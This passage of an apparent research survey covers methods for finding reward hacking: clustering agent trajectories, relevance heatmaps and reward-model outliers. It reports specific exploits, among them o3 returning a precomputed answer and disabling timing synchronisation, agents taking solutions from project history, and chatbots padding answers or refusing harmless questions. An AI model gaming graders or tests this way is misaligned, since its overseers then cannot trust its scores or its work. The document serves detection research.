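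A developer can use an agent's runs from before training as the reference set. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on ordinary programming problems before and after training that encouraged hacking. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% for one model and from 4% to 41% for another, while the third reached 17%. An exploit that becomes this common should occupy a region of the embedding that contains few reference runs. But training also changes how an agent does legitimate work, so many of the new regions will be harmless. The reference runs also have to predate the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained hacks, so runs collected after that stage could already include some.

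Using an earlier model as the reference also requires a representation that still works after training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* provides some evidence that this is possible. The researchers trained a monitor on the internal states of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked in their coding tasks. They then applied the monitor unchanged to a version of the model that had learned to hack through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, and it distinguished hacking tokens from others with an AUC of 0.995. However, they had trained the monitor on synthetic examples of the hacks they expected, so the result does not show that it would find an unexpected one.

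The reward itself can be informative if it is surprisingly high for the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes reading unusually high-scoring runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed. It also disabled the synchronisation needed to measure its running time, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

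Searching for high scores fails when many honest runs reach the maximum score. For tasks with scores capped at 1, METR had a language model read the logs instead. METR also compared the two methods on one set of research runs, where together they found five hacks. Both methods found two of them, the language model alone found another two, and the search for high scores alone found one.

Someone also has to decide how high a reward must be to count as surprising. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculated the shortest running time that the hardware allows for each of 235 GPU tasks. If a program appears to beat this limit, something must be wrong with its output, the timing or the calculation. The limit would not expose an exploit that makes a slow program look moderately fast. Lin and colleagues used runtime checks and code analysis, rather than this limit, to flag 14.5%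 of their agent's submissions for reward hacking.

### Hidden tests in Domino's mixture model

Domino groups images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions. One could adapt it to trajectories by replacing the label with the proxy reward $r_i$ and the prediction with the result of the hidden tests $h_i$. If both are either 0 or 1, the quantity to maximise becomes

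$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S^{(j)})\, P(z_i \mid S^{(j)})\, P(r_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}\, P(h_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}.$$

As before, $z_i$ is the embedding and $P(S^{(j)})$ is the share of the data in cluster $j$. A classifier makes an error when its prediction disagrees with the label. Here, the suspicious case is a run with $r_i = 1$ and $h_i = 0$, which passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. A larger $\gamma$ makes the algorithm more likely to separate such runs from genuine successes that look similar in the embedding.

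After fitting the model, a reviewer could rank the clusters by

$$P(r = 1 \mid S^{(j)}) - P(h = 1 \mid S^{(j)}),$$

which is the gap between the two success rates in cluster $j$, and start reading where it is largest. If the data contain only full-reward runs, $r_i$ is always 1 and its factor has no effect, so the hidden tests provide all the information about errors. A comparison group could enter the formula in the same way. In that case, $h_i$ would be replaced by a variable that records which model produced the run, and the algorithm would tend to form clusters dominated by a single model.

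This adaptation is hypothetical, since Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino only on classifiers of images and brain recordings. It could also miss shortcuts that the hidden tests miss. In the three cases where Claude Code's shortcuts passed the hidden tests of Gabor and colleagues, both $r_i$ and $h_i$ would be 1, so the model would treat these runs as successes, and only their embeddings could distinguish them from legitimate ones.

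### Trajectories, segments or single actions

The choice of unit determines how much of each item consists of the exploit. In the research runs of Li and colleagues, the median was one hacking command among 264. Averaging the embeddings of all the commands in such a run would give the hack less than 0.4% of the weight, and the run would probably end up next to honest runs on the same task. Clustering single actions, as Zhong and colleagues did, avoids this dilution. The problem is smaller when an agent hacks persistently, and some runs in Li and colleagues' collection contained as many as 383 hacking commands.

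Single actions lack context, however. Opening a file and later typing a number into a program are both ordinary actions, and the exploit may be only that the number came from the file. Other faults are spread over a whole program, so no single command contains them. For example, some agents in SpecBench wrote features that worked separately but didn't share data, as they would need to in a working system.

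A segment of several consecutive actions is a compromise. It captures both the opening of the file and the use of its contents only if both fall within it. Using segments also requires choosing a fixed length or a rule for detecting where the behaviour changes.

One can also cluster much smaller units and then follow each run from cluster to cluster. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* does this with the model's internal state at each token. In one run, the model had to split a given integer into six summands whose digits were all 0, 4 or 7. The run first passed through clusters for mathematical reasoning and for checking examples, then moved to clusters for reasoning about the evaluator and for writing an exploit, an object that counts as equal to anything. A reader could follow the order of events from this sequence, which a single cluster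 label for the whole run would hide. The representation did not use hacking labels, although the text used to train it included hacks.

Small units also make it harder to count cases. A cluster of 50 similar actions may come from 50 runs or from one run in which the agent repeated itself, so a reviewer has to check how many runs it represents.

### Text, summaries or network states

Raw text is the simplest input to an embedding, but the resulting embeddings tend to group actions by software project. Zhong and colleagues ran their method with and without their summaries. On one collection of software repairs, the first confirmed exploit appeared on average at position 3 in the suggested reading order with summaries and at position 31 without them. The differences were smaller in their two other collections.

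Summaries also lose information. Zhong and colleagues require each summary to mention whether an action failed, but forbid describing the content of successful output. A summary can therefore record that an agent read a project's history, but would normally omit that the history contained the finished solution. A reviewer can still find this in the original log if the cluster seems interesting enough to open.

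Even the full log may not contain enough information to tell whether an agent hacked its reward. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged whether each of 40 runs contained reward hacking, given the task, the agent's log and the official result. It was right only 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The log shows what the agent tried, but whether the attempt affected the reward depends on the grading code and on what the grader read. The sample is small, and judges did much better on the simpler problems of Gabor and colleagues. Still, the result suggests adding the grader's records to the log before clustering.

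With access to the model, one can cluster its internal states or gradients instead of its text. Gradients describe how the model's parameters would change if it were trained on a given response. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compresses the gradients into a "fingerprint" for each response and sorts the fingerprints into two groups with k-means. An expert who has not been told about the loophole then reads samples and decides which group contains the hacks. The influence method for images similarly grouped cases by their relation to training.

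The method comes close to a search for unknown exploits, but using two groups assumes that hacking is the main difference between the responses. If only 1% of them contain a hack, k-means may well split them by some other feature, such as the type of problem. Outside researchers who have only a commercial model's logs can't use its gradients or internal states.

### Whether to keep only high-reward runs

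Restricting the search to high-reward runs removes many honest failures. Khalifa and colleagues argue for such a filter when measuring how often a model hacks, because a run that fails the visible tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the tests. If such runs were counted, a model too weak to pass any test would appear perfectly honest.

The filter also removes failed attempts at an exploit. On the clearly specified problems of Gabor and colleagues, the three coding agents produced five hacks, two of which failed a visible test. Claude Code also wrote 30 heuristic programs, such as ones that return a fixed guess for large inputs, and 24 failed a visible test. METR found hacks among the high-scoring runs in three groups of tasks, then read every o3 run on those tasks and found far more, because many attempts had failed.

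Some benchmarks therefore record attempts separately from rewards. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt if the agent's commands make its purpose clear, even if the agent later reversed the attempt or the system blocked it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run counts as an attempt if it scores at least 0.3 and as an exploit if it scores at least 0.85. The exploit counts as successful only if the run also earned the reward.

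Clustering only the high-reward runs is enough to find out which scores are inflated. When looking for unknown exploits, including failed attempts can help, because several failures and one success may form a cluster where the success alone would not. But including failures also adds material to sort through. For example, about a third of Claude Code's solutions to the clearly specified problems were honest attempts that failed a visible test. One compromise is to cluster all runs but read the high-reward runs in each cluster first.

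### Trajectory clustering in games and control tasks

Researchers have also clustered the trajectories of agents that play games or control simulated machines. Three such studies produced groups that people could interpret, but none tested whether the groups would reveal an exploit.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). The researchers grouped short sequences of play without labels. The groups included tactics familiar from human players, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. They then compared how often different agents and humans used each tactic. Among the agents, only those with a network that worked on two time scales waited in the opponents' base. The comparison picked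 out a distinctive behaviour, though waiting in the base is a legitimate tactic in this game.

Jaderberg and colleagues also mapped the agents' internal states, which clustered by the situation in the game, such as the status of the flags and the type of room. Clustering internal states to find exploits may similarly group runs that faced the same situation, even if the agents responded to it differently.

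*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) clusters whole trajectories of several agents acting together, without using the reward. In its first example, three agents earn reward by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar total rewards, although the agents had settled on different hills. To detect such differences, a neural network compresses each trajectory into one short code for the group and one for each agent. A second network has to reproduce each agent's actions from that agent's code, so the codes must contain information about behaviour. Trajectories with similar codes form a cluster.

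Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested a game with two regions, A and B, in which two agents earned reward if both were in A or if either one was in A and the other in B. The group codes formed three main clusters, one for each rewarded combination. In the hill-climbing task, they divided the trajectories into five equal-sized classes by total reward. A small network predicted the class from the group code with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The codes therefore contained some information about reward, even though the method never received reward data.

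In the most relevant test, Omidshafiei and colleagues mixed 400 hide-and-seek trajectories from four stages of training, which OpenAI had labelled with descriptions such as "fort building" and "ramp use". The clusters matched these labels well, but the labels described ordinary strategies that people had already identified. They mention that agents in an earlier hide-and-seek study had learned to exploit the game's physics engine, and that people had discovered this by inspecting trajectories. They did not test whether their clusters would have revealed this exploit.

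They also found several ways of running in a simulated cheetah with separate agents controlling its front and back legs. In one, the cheetah moved forward by subtly vibrating its limbs, which might be an efficient way to run or might exploit a flaw in the simulation. Someone searching for exploits would have to examine such a case, but the study only described the movement.

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, came closer to looking for faults. They used Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car must leave a valley and may have to roll back and forth to gain enough energy. The agent lost one point per time step and earned 100 at the goal. They ran it from 100 starting states and recorded 64 internal activations at each step. They reduced these to 13 dimensions, split the trajectories wherever their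 direction changed quickly, and clustered the resulting segments. This gave 42 clusters, compared with 17 without the reduction.

In one cluster, the car usually accelerated towards the goal and reached it directly, but in one run it started this way and then had to turn back. When Remman and Lekkas forced the car to accelerate away from the goal in the first step, its total reward rose from 17 to 22. A similar correction in another cluster raised the reward from 37 to 41. Each improvement applied to a single starting state, and they acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found both problems without clustering.

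These faults lowered the reward, so a rise in reward could confirm that the corrections worked. Correcting an exploit would normally lower the reward, so a reviewer would need another measure to confirm the correction. Remman and Lekkas also assigned every segment the algorithm had classified as noise to a nearby cluster. This gives a complete picture of common behaviour, but it could hide a rare exploit in a large cluster of ordinary segments.

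### How clustering changes the odds of finding an exploit

An invented example shows how much clustering can help and when it does not. Suppose a developer has 2,000 full-reward runs, of which 20 contain an exploit, and has time to read 100. If the developer picks the 100 runs at random, the probability of reading at least one exploit is

$$1 - \binom{1980}{100} \Big/ \binom{2000}{100} \approx 0.64.$$

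Now suppose an algorithm sorts the runs into 20 clusters, and the developer reads five from each. If 18 of the exploits are in one cluster of 25 runs, that cluster contains only seven honest runs. The developer misses the exploit there only if all five runs come from those seven. The probability of finding at least one exploit is therefore at least

$$1 - \binom{7}{5} \Big/ \binom{25}{5} = 1 - \frac{21}{53{,}130} \approx 0.9996.$$

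If the algorithm instead creates 20 clusters of 100 runs with one exploit in each, the developer has a 5% chance of finding the exploit in any given cluster. The probability of finding at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, the same as when reading runs at random. The clusters may reflect real differences between the runs, such as task type, but these differences are unrelated to the exploit.

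Clustering can even reduce the chance of finding an exploit. Suppose 18 of 20 exploits are in one cluster of 300 runs and the other two are in ordinary clusters of about 90 runs. A developer who reads five runs from each cluster sees less than 2% of the large one and is likely to miss the exploits there.

| Reading plan for 100 runs | Where the exploits are | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|---|
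| Random | Anywhere | 64% |
| Five from each of 20 clusters | 18 in a cluster of 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Five from each of 20 clusters | One in each cluster of 100 | 64% |
| Five from each of 20 clusters | 18 in a cluster of 300 | About 35% |

The developer could avoid the loss in the last case by reading more runs from larger clusters. Reading 5% of every cluster would bring the probability back to about 64%, but the developer would then read only one or two runs from a cluster of 25. A second measure, such as hidden tests, could show which clusters deserve more attention.

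These figures assume that the developer recognises every exploit they read. If they have a 50% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, random reading succeeds about 40% of the time. Reading five runs from a cluster where 18 of the 25 contain the exploit still succeeds about 90% of the time, because on average between three and four of those five runs contain it. In practice, a developer who misses one exploit is more likely to miss similar ones. For example, a developer who doesn't know that a project's history can contain the finished solution may dismiss all the exploits that rely on it.

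## Atari Pinball and the clustering of a network's attention

Video Pinball is a game for the Atari 2600 console. The player keeps a ball in play with flippers and can also nudge the table. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a neural network that scored higher at it than human players. The network played without the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. (Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.)

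The same study introduced spectral relevance analysis, which clusters records of the pixels that drove each of a network's decisions. People had already found the nudging by looking at individual records. The clustering revealed a different shortcut, in a network that classifies photographs.

### How people found the nudging

The network receives the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. It outputs an estimate of the long-term reward for each available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

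To see which pixels contributed to a choice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the network's output for the chosen action and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, neuron $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

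The total relevance is conserved, so the relevance values of all pixels add up to the original output. These values can be drawn as a heatmap, and "attention" in this section means a concentration of relevance in a heatmap.

After long training, the Pinball heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches, with no relevance on the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the games behind these heatmaps and saw the network nudging the table. It first steered the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, while the heatmaps also highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved to a similar passage at the top left, and the network sent the ball through it repeatedly. Each pass scored points and increased a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. Too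 much nudging makes the game declare a "tilt", but the network stayed below that threshold.

Whether this is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider it acceptable in an Atari game, whose rules allow nudging, but say that people may regard it as cheating. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong movements, so the strategy would probably fail there.

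They also argue that the heatmaps made the strategy evident from a single game, whereas someone watching only the screen would need many more games to notice that the flippers didn't matter. They did not test this with observers. Counting the network's actions might have revealed the same thing, since it played only by nudging.

### What a heatmap can hide

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that the outputs of game-playing networks combine the value of the current situation with the value of each action. A scoring switch may therefore be bright in a heatmap because the ball is in a good place, and not because the switch prompted a particular nudge.

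Whether clustering reveals a strategy also depends on the technique that produces the heatmaps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. Relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel once the network had learned this strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output. Those maps highlighted the area around the ball but never the tunnel, so clustering them would probably not have revealed the strategy.

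A heatmap can also make a shortcut look like sensible play. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.6% correlated, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). An agent could therefore track the opponent instead of the ball. Heatmaps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, but an agent that aims the ball past its opponent would probably produce the same highlights.

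### From heatmaps to a number of strategies

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every input of interest, such as all photographs of horses.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. They used 20 × 20 cells for the photographs and obtained similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
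3. Link each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is about the logarithm of the number of heatmaps.
4. Estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links.
5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and show the clusters to a person.

The matrix in the fourth step is the graph Laplacian,

$$L = D - W,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. To see why it helps to count clusters, give each heatmap $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

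$$v^{\top} L v = \sum_{\text{linked pairs } i,j} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

This sum is zero only if each pair of linked heatmaps has the same number. If the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has two eigenvalues equal to zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

Real groups are rarely completely separate. Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, and each heatmap is linked to the other two in its group. Without links between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With a single link between them, the eigenvalues become approximately 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second is no longer zero, but the large jump after it, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. If the groups overlap heavily, there is no clear gap and the number of clusters becomes a matter of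 judgement. For the photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which allows comparisons between collections of different sizes.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation techniques, describes the method as explaining each decision, normalising the explanations and clustering them. It notes that any explanation technique could supply the input, not only relevance propagation. The heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are but not what they depict. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) compares the original method with a variant that clusters heatmaps and images together.

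### Clusters in recorded Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the games after studying them by eye, and expected it to recover the phases of play they had seen. They recorded about 95 seconds of each game, which gave 941 points in time for Pinball and 931 for Breakout.

The Pinball heatmaps formed three main clusters, although the eigengap was less pronounced than for Breakout. The first cluster covered the early part of the game, about 30% of the recording, when the network was moving the ball towards the top right. The second and third covered the repeated passes at the top left, one with the ball high and the other with it low. This phase took up about half of the recording. The network eventually lost control of the ball and returned to the first phase.

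In Breakout, the largest cluster came from the early game, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller, clearly separate cluster came from the end, when the ball was bouncing above the wall. Clustering the heatmaps summarized the phases of the game more clearly than clustering the game frames, which produced many small groups, mostly of frames from the same stretch of time.

The second and third Pinball clusters contain the endless scoring. A reviewer who opened them would have seen the ball pass the same switch repeatedly and might have become suspicious. But these two clusters differ from each other only in the height of the ball, and from the first cluster in the part of the table the network was aiming for. The nudging occurred in all three. All the heatmaps came from one recording of a network that never relied on the flippers, so there was no normal play to contrast with the nudging.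 The clusters describe phases of play in retrospect and do not show that clustering would have found the exploit.

A comparison group might have helped, for example heatmaps from an earlier stage of training. Lapuschkin and colleagues made such a comparison for Breakout, though without clustering. They saved 200 versions of the network during each of six training runs and gave all of them the same recorded frames. For each version, they measured the relative relevance of three objects (the ball, the paddle and the tunnel):

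$$r = \frac{R_{\text{object}} / A_{\text{object}}}{R_{\text{frame}} / A_{\text{frame}}}.$$

$R$ is the relevance on the object or on the whole frame, and $A$ is the number of pixels it covers. A value above 1 means the object receives more than its share of the relevance. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and the tunnel only after about 40 of the 200 training stages. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach by comparing how attention develops under different reward functions and learning algorithms. In Pinball, a similar curve for the flippers could have shown their relevance disappearing, but only if someone had thought to measure it. Clustering heatmaps from several training stages together would not require choosing an object in advance.

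### The horse tag and the padding

The study's other experiments used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with an older image classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of local image features. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that don't.

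The heatmaps showed that the older classifier relied heavily on a copyright tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag from a horse photograph made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse. Like the chest drains in X-rays, the tag was a visible feature that went with the label but not the one the classifier should have detected. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag.

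The researchers already knew about the tag, which people had found in individual heatmaps before the clustering, but they used recommended settings from a tutorial instead of adjusting them to find it. SpRAy divided the horse heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles from riding competitions. The researchers also ranked all 20 classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when the heatmaps split into groups, and "horse" came first for the older classifier. This ranking would have given someone who didn't know about the tag a good reason to start with the horses.

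The deep network didn't use the tag, but it did use padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue bands. The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used these bands.

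SpRAy drew attention to the aeroplanes because their eigenvalues had unusually large gaps. A t-SNE map showed a small cluster of heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. To test whether the padding really affected the network, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced it in several ways:

| Change to the padding | Effect on the network's score for "aeroplane" in aeroplane photographs |
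|---|---|
| Random noise | Largest decrease |
| One random colour | Smaller decrease than with noise |
| Sky blue | Small decrease on average, and a slight increase in some images |

Cropping the photographs to a square instead of padding them lowered the score even more than sky-blue padding did. Sky-blue padding also made the network more likely to classify photographs without aeroplanes as containing one. The effect was stronger with bands above and below the photograph than with bands at the sides, which makes sense because a plane in flight often has empty sky above and below it.

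This shortcut counts as a new finding in the sense used for exploits, although it concerns a classifier and not an agent, because nobody had reported it before, clustering pointed to it, and a separate experiment confirmed it. The network relied on the padding only partly, which may explain why people overlooked it. A faint pattern is easy to dismiss in one heatmap, but it can form a cluster if it recurs in the same place across many.

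The padding was also better suited to clustering than the nudging was. It affected some aeroplane photographs much more than others, so the affected heatmaps could separate from the rest. There was also little to review, because the eigenvalues narrowed 20 classes down to a few and the suspicious cluster was small.

### A search through ImageNet

A person can read the eigenvalues of each class when there are 20 classes. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. For collections this large, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added an automatic ranking in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They clustered the heatmaps of each class in several ways, compared the distance between clusters with the spread within them, and ranked the classes with well-separated clusters first.

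They tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured about 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. The score was high for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8 it was close to zero, although the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. So a low score did not guarantee that a network had ignored the colour.

On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues checked the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest-ranked and 63 random ones by hand. The score agreed well with their judgement of which classes contained a possible shortcut among the highest-ranked classes, but it was little better than chance among the others. Even some of the lowest-ranked classes had possible shortcuts. Anders and colleagues developed the score themselves, and they describe their judgements as subjective.

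The clusters revealed watermarks on photographs of garbage trucks and cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequins wearing stoles. For swimming trunks, the two most separate clusters contained good examples of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not evidence of them, so a reviewer who opened only the top cluster would have missed this problem.

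Some of the patterns also mattered less than the heatmaps suggested. Anders and colleagues found that a network's accuracy collapsed when they added a jigsaw pattern to every test image, but hardly changed when they added the garbage-truck watermark instead. So even a distinct cluster with an obvious explanation is only a candidate until an experiment shows that the feature affects the outcome.

Another of their experiments suggests why searching for outliers may not be enough. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in a training set, then applied an existing method for finding outliers in the network's internal activations. It detected the altered images no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. In a second training set, they put the patch on images of all classes and relabelled those images as aeroplanes, and the method detected them perfectly. An aeroplane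 with a small patch is still mostly an ordinary aeroplane, so it stands out less than a frog labelled as an aeroplane.

### An independent test in 2026

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether SpRAy could find groups of images accurately enough to help repair a classifier. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation and contained a known shortcut. Few images broke the pattern. In one dataset of faces, for example, images of smiling people usually had a bold watermark and the others usually had a faint one. Only ten of the 500 faces without a smile had a bold watermark.

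SpRAy was almost perfect on simple artificial images where the background brightness revealed the answer. On the faces, it put 30 unsmiling people in the group with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. This was surprising because SpRAy's original success had involved a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender suggest that the small number of exceptions and the continuous scale from faint to bold made the task harder. They obtained no usable groups in a second version with a different distribution of watermarks.

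They also failed when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. Gender affects many parts of a face, so it does not produce one simple pattern in the heatmaps. Clustering the maps often grouped the photographs by background colour instead. In microscope images of tissue, the intended shortcut was a colour difference between two hospitals, but the method picked up a black bar across a few images.

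These failures count against SpRAy as a way to label a known shortcut, but they matter less for an open-ended search. Delzer and Bender think the background colour was probably correlated with hair colour in their sample, and the black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. Both could have been unplanned shortcuts. The study did not follow them up, so it is unclear whether the classifiers relied on either.

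The amount of human help the method needed is a more serious problem for finding unknown exploits. Standard algorithms, including k-means and HDBSCAN, almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps, after trying many settings and several layers of the network. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the results.

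The quality of individual heatmaps did not reliably predict whether the clusters would be useful either. Easily interpreted heatmaps of the face photographs did not necessarily lead to useful clusters, while poorer-looking heatmaps of the artificial images often did. Delzer and Bender conclude that the patterns need to be consistent within a group and different between groups. A reviewer can't check this in advance for an exploit that nobody has described.

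## Chatbot training and outliers in a reward model's internal space

Chatbot developers often use one neural network to score another's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot first learns to imitate example conversations. People then compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The chatbot then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. These scores are the proxy reward, and a trajectory consists of one prompt, one response and one score.

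The reward model $r$ learns by treating the probability that people prefer response $x_w$ to response $x_l$ as

$$P(x_w \succ x_l) = \sigma\big(r(x_w) - r(x_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It can pick up features that merely accompany good responses. People often prefer detailed answers, for example, so a reward model may come to favour length itself, and the chatbot then learns to pad. In one case, a user asked what soil suits a cactus. The chatbot answered, wished the user happy gardening and then added steps for moving a succulent outdoors. Another common exploit is excessive caution, where the chatbot refuses a harmless question.

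*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model designed to ignore such irrelevant features. It reports that padded, evasive and off-topic responses tended to be outliers in the model's internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a statistical test.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

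InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers $S$, typically 128 of them, and calculates the reward from that list alone. The compression follows a principle called the information bottleneck. Let $X$ be the text and $Y$ the human preference. Training aims to maximise

$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information that helps predict the preference. The second penalises any other information about the text, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

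Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so InfoRM uses an approximation. For each of the 128 numbers, the network produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, then draws a random value from that range. Each number adds a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

to the training objective, multiplied by $\beta$. The cost is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$ for every text, in which case the number is pure noise and contains no information. The network therefore has a reason to encode a detail only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the cost.

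The compression seems to remove little useful information. With Llama2-7B as the underlying language model, InfoRM predicted preferences on familiar data about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (73.7% vs. 73.6%). It was more accurate on RewardBench, which differs from its training data (68.7% vs. 64.9%). Chatbots trained against it also wrote shorter responses.

### From distance to a flag

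The reference set consists of responses that the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu$ of their representations and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. They then measure how far a later response $s$ lies from this set by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}.$$

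Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much variation is normal in each direction. Suppose a representation had only two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 in the reference set. A response that differs from the mean only in the first number, by 10, has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A response that differs only in the second number, by 5, has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

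For Llama2-7B on one set of prompts, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the labelled exploits from other responses. The two groups overlapped heavily with Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, which compares only directions, nearly all responses had values close to zero.

If the reference representations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the representation. Each response then has a p-value, the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far away. The test flags responses with a p-value below 0.01. Miao and colleagues call the share of flagged responses the *Mahalanobis outlier probability* and use it to measure how severe the reward hacking is.

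### False alarms among normal responses

If the Gaussian assumption holds, a threshold of 0.01 flags 1% of normal responses, so 10,000 normal responses will produce about 100 flags even if the chatbot has learned no exploit. The flags are therefore more or less useful for finding exploits depending on how common exploits are. The following calculation assumes that the test flags every exploit and that the reader recognises each one.

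| Exploits among 10,000 responses | Total flags | Share of flags that are exploits | Average position of first exploit, reading flags in random order | Average position, reading all responses in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | – | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 10th | 909th |
| 100 | 199 | 50% | 2nd | 99th |
| 1,000 | 1,090 | 92% | 1st | 10th |

Even when nine in ten flags are false alarms, the test would save a reader a lot of work, but a flag alone would be poor evidence that a response is an exploit.

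The calculation also assumes that normal responses vary in the same way after training as before, and a small change can produce many more false flags. With 128 numbers, the squared distance of a normal response from the mean averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168, which correspond to distances of about 11.3 and 13. If training made normal responses 10% more spread out in every direction, about 24% of them would cross the cut-off. A reader looking for ten exploits among 10,000 responses would then have to check about 220 flagged responses on average to find the first, instead of ten.

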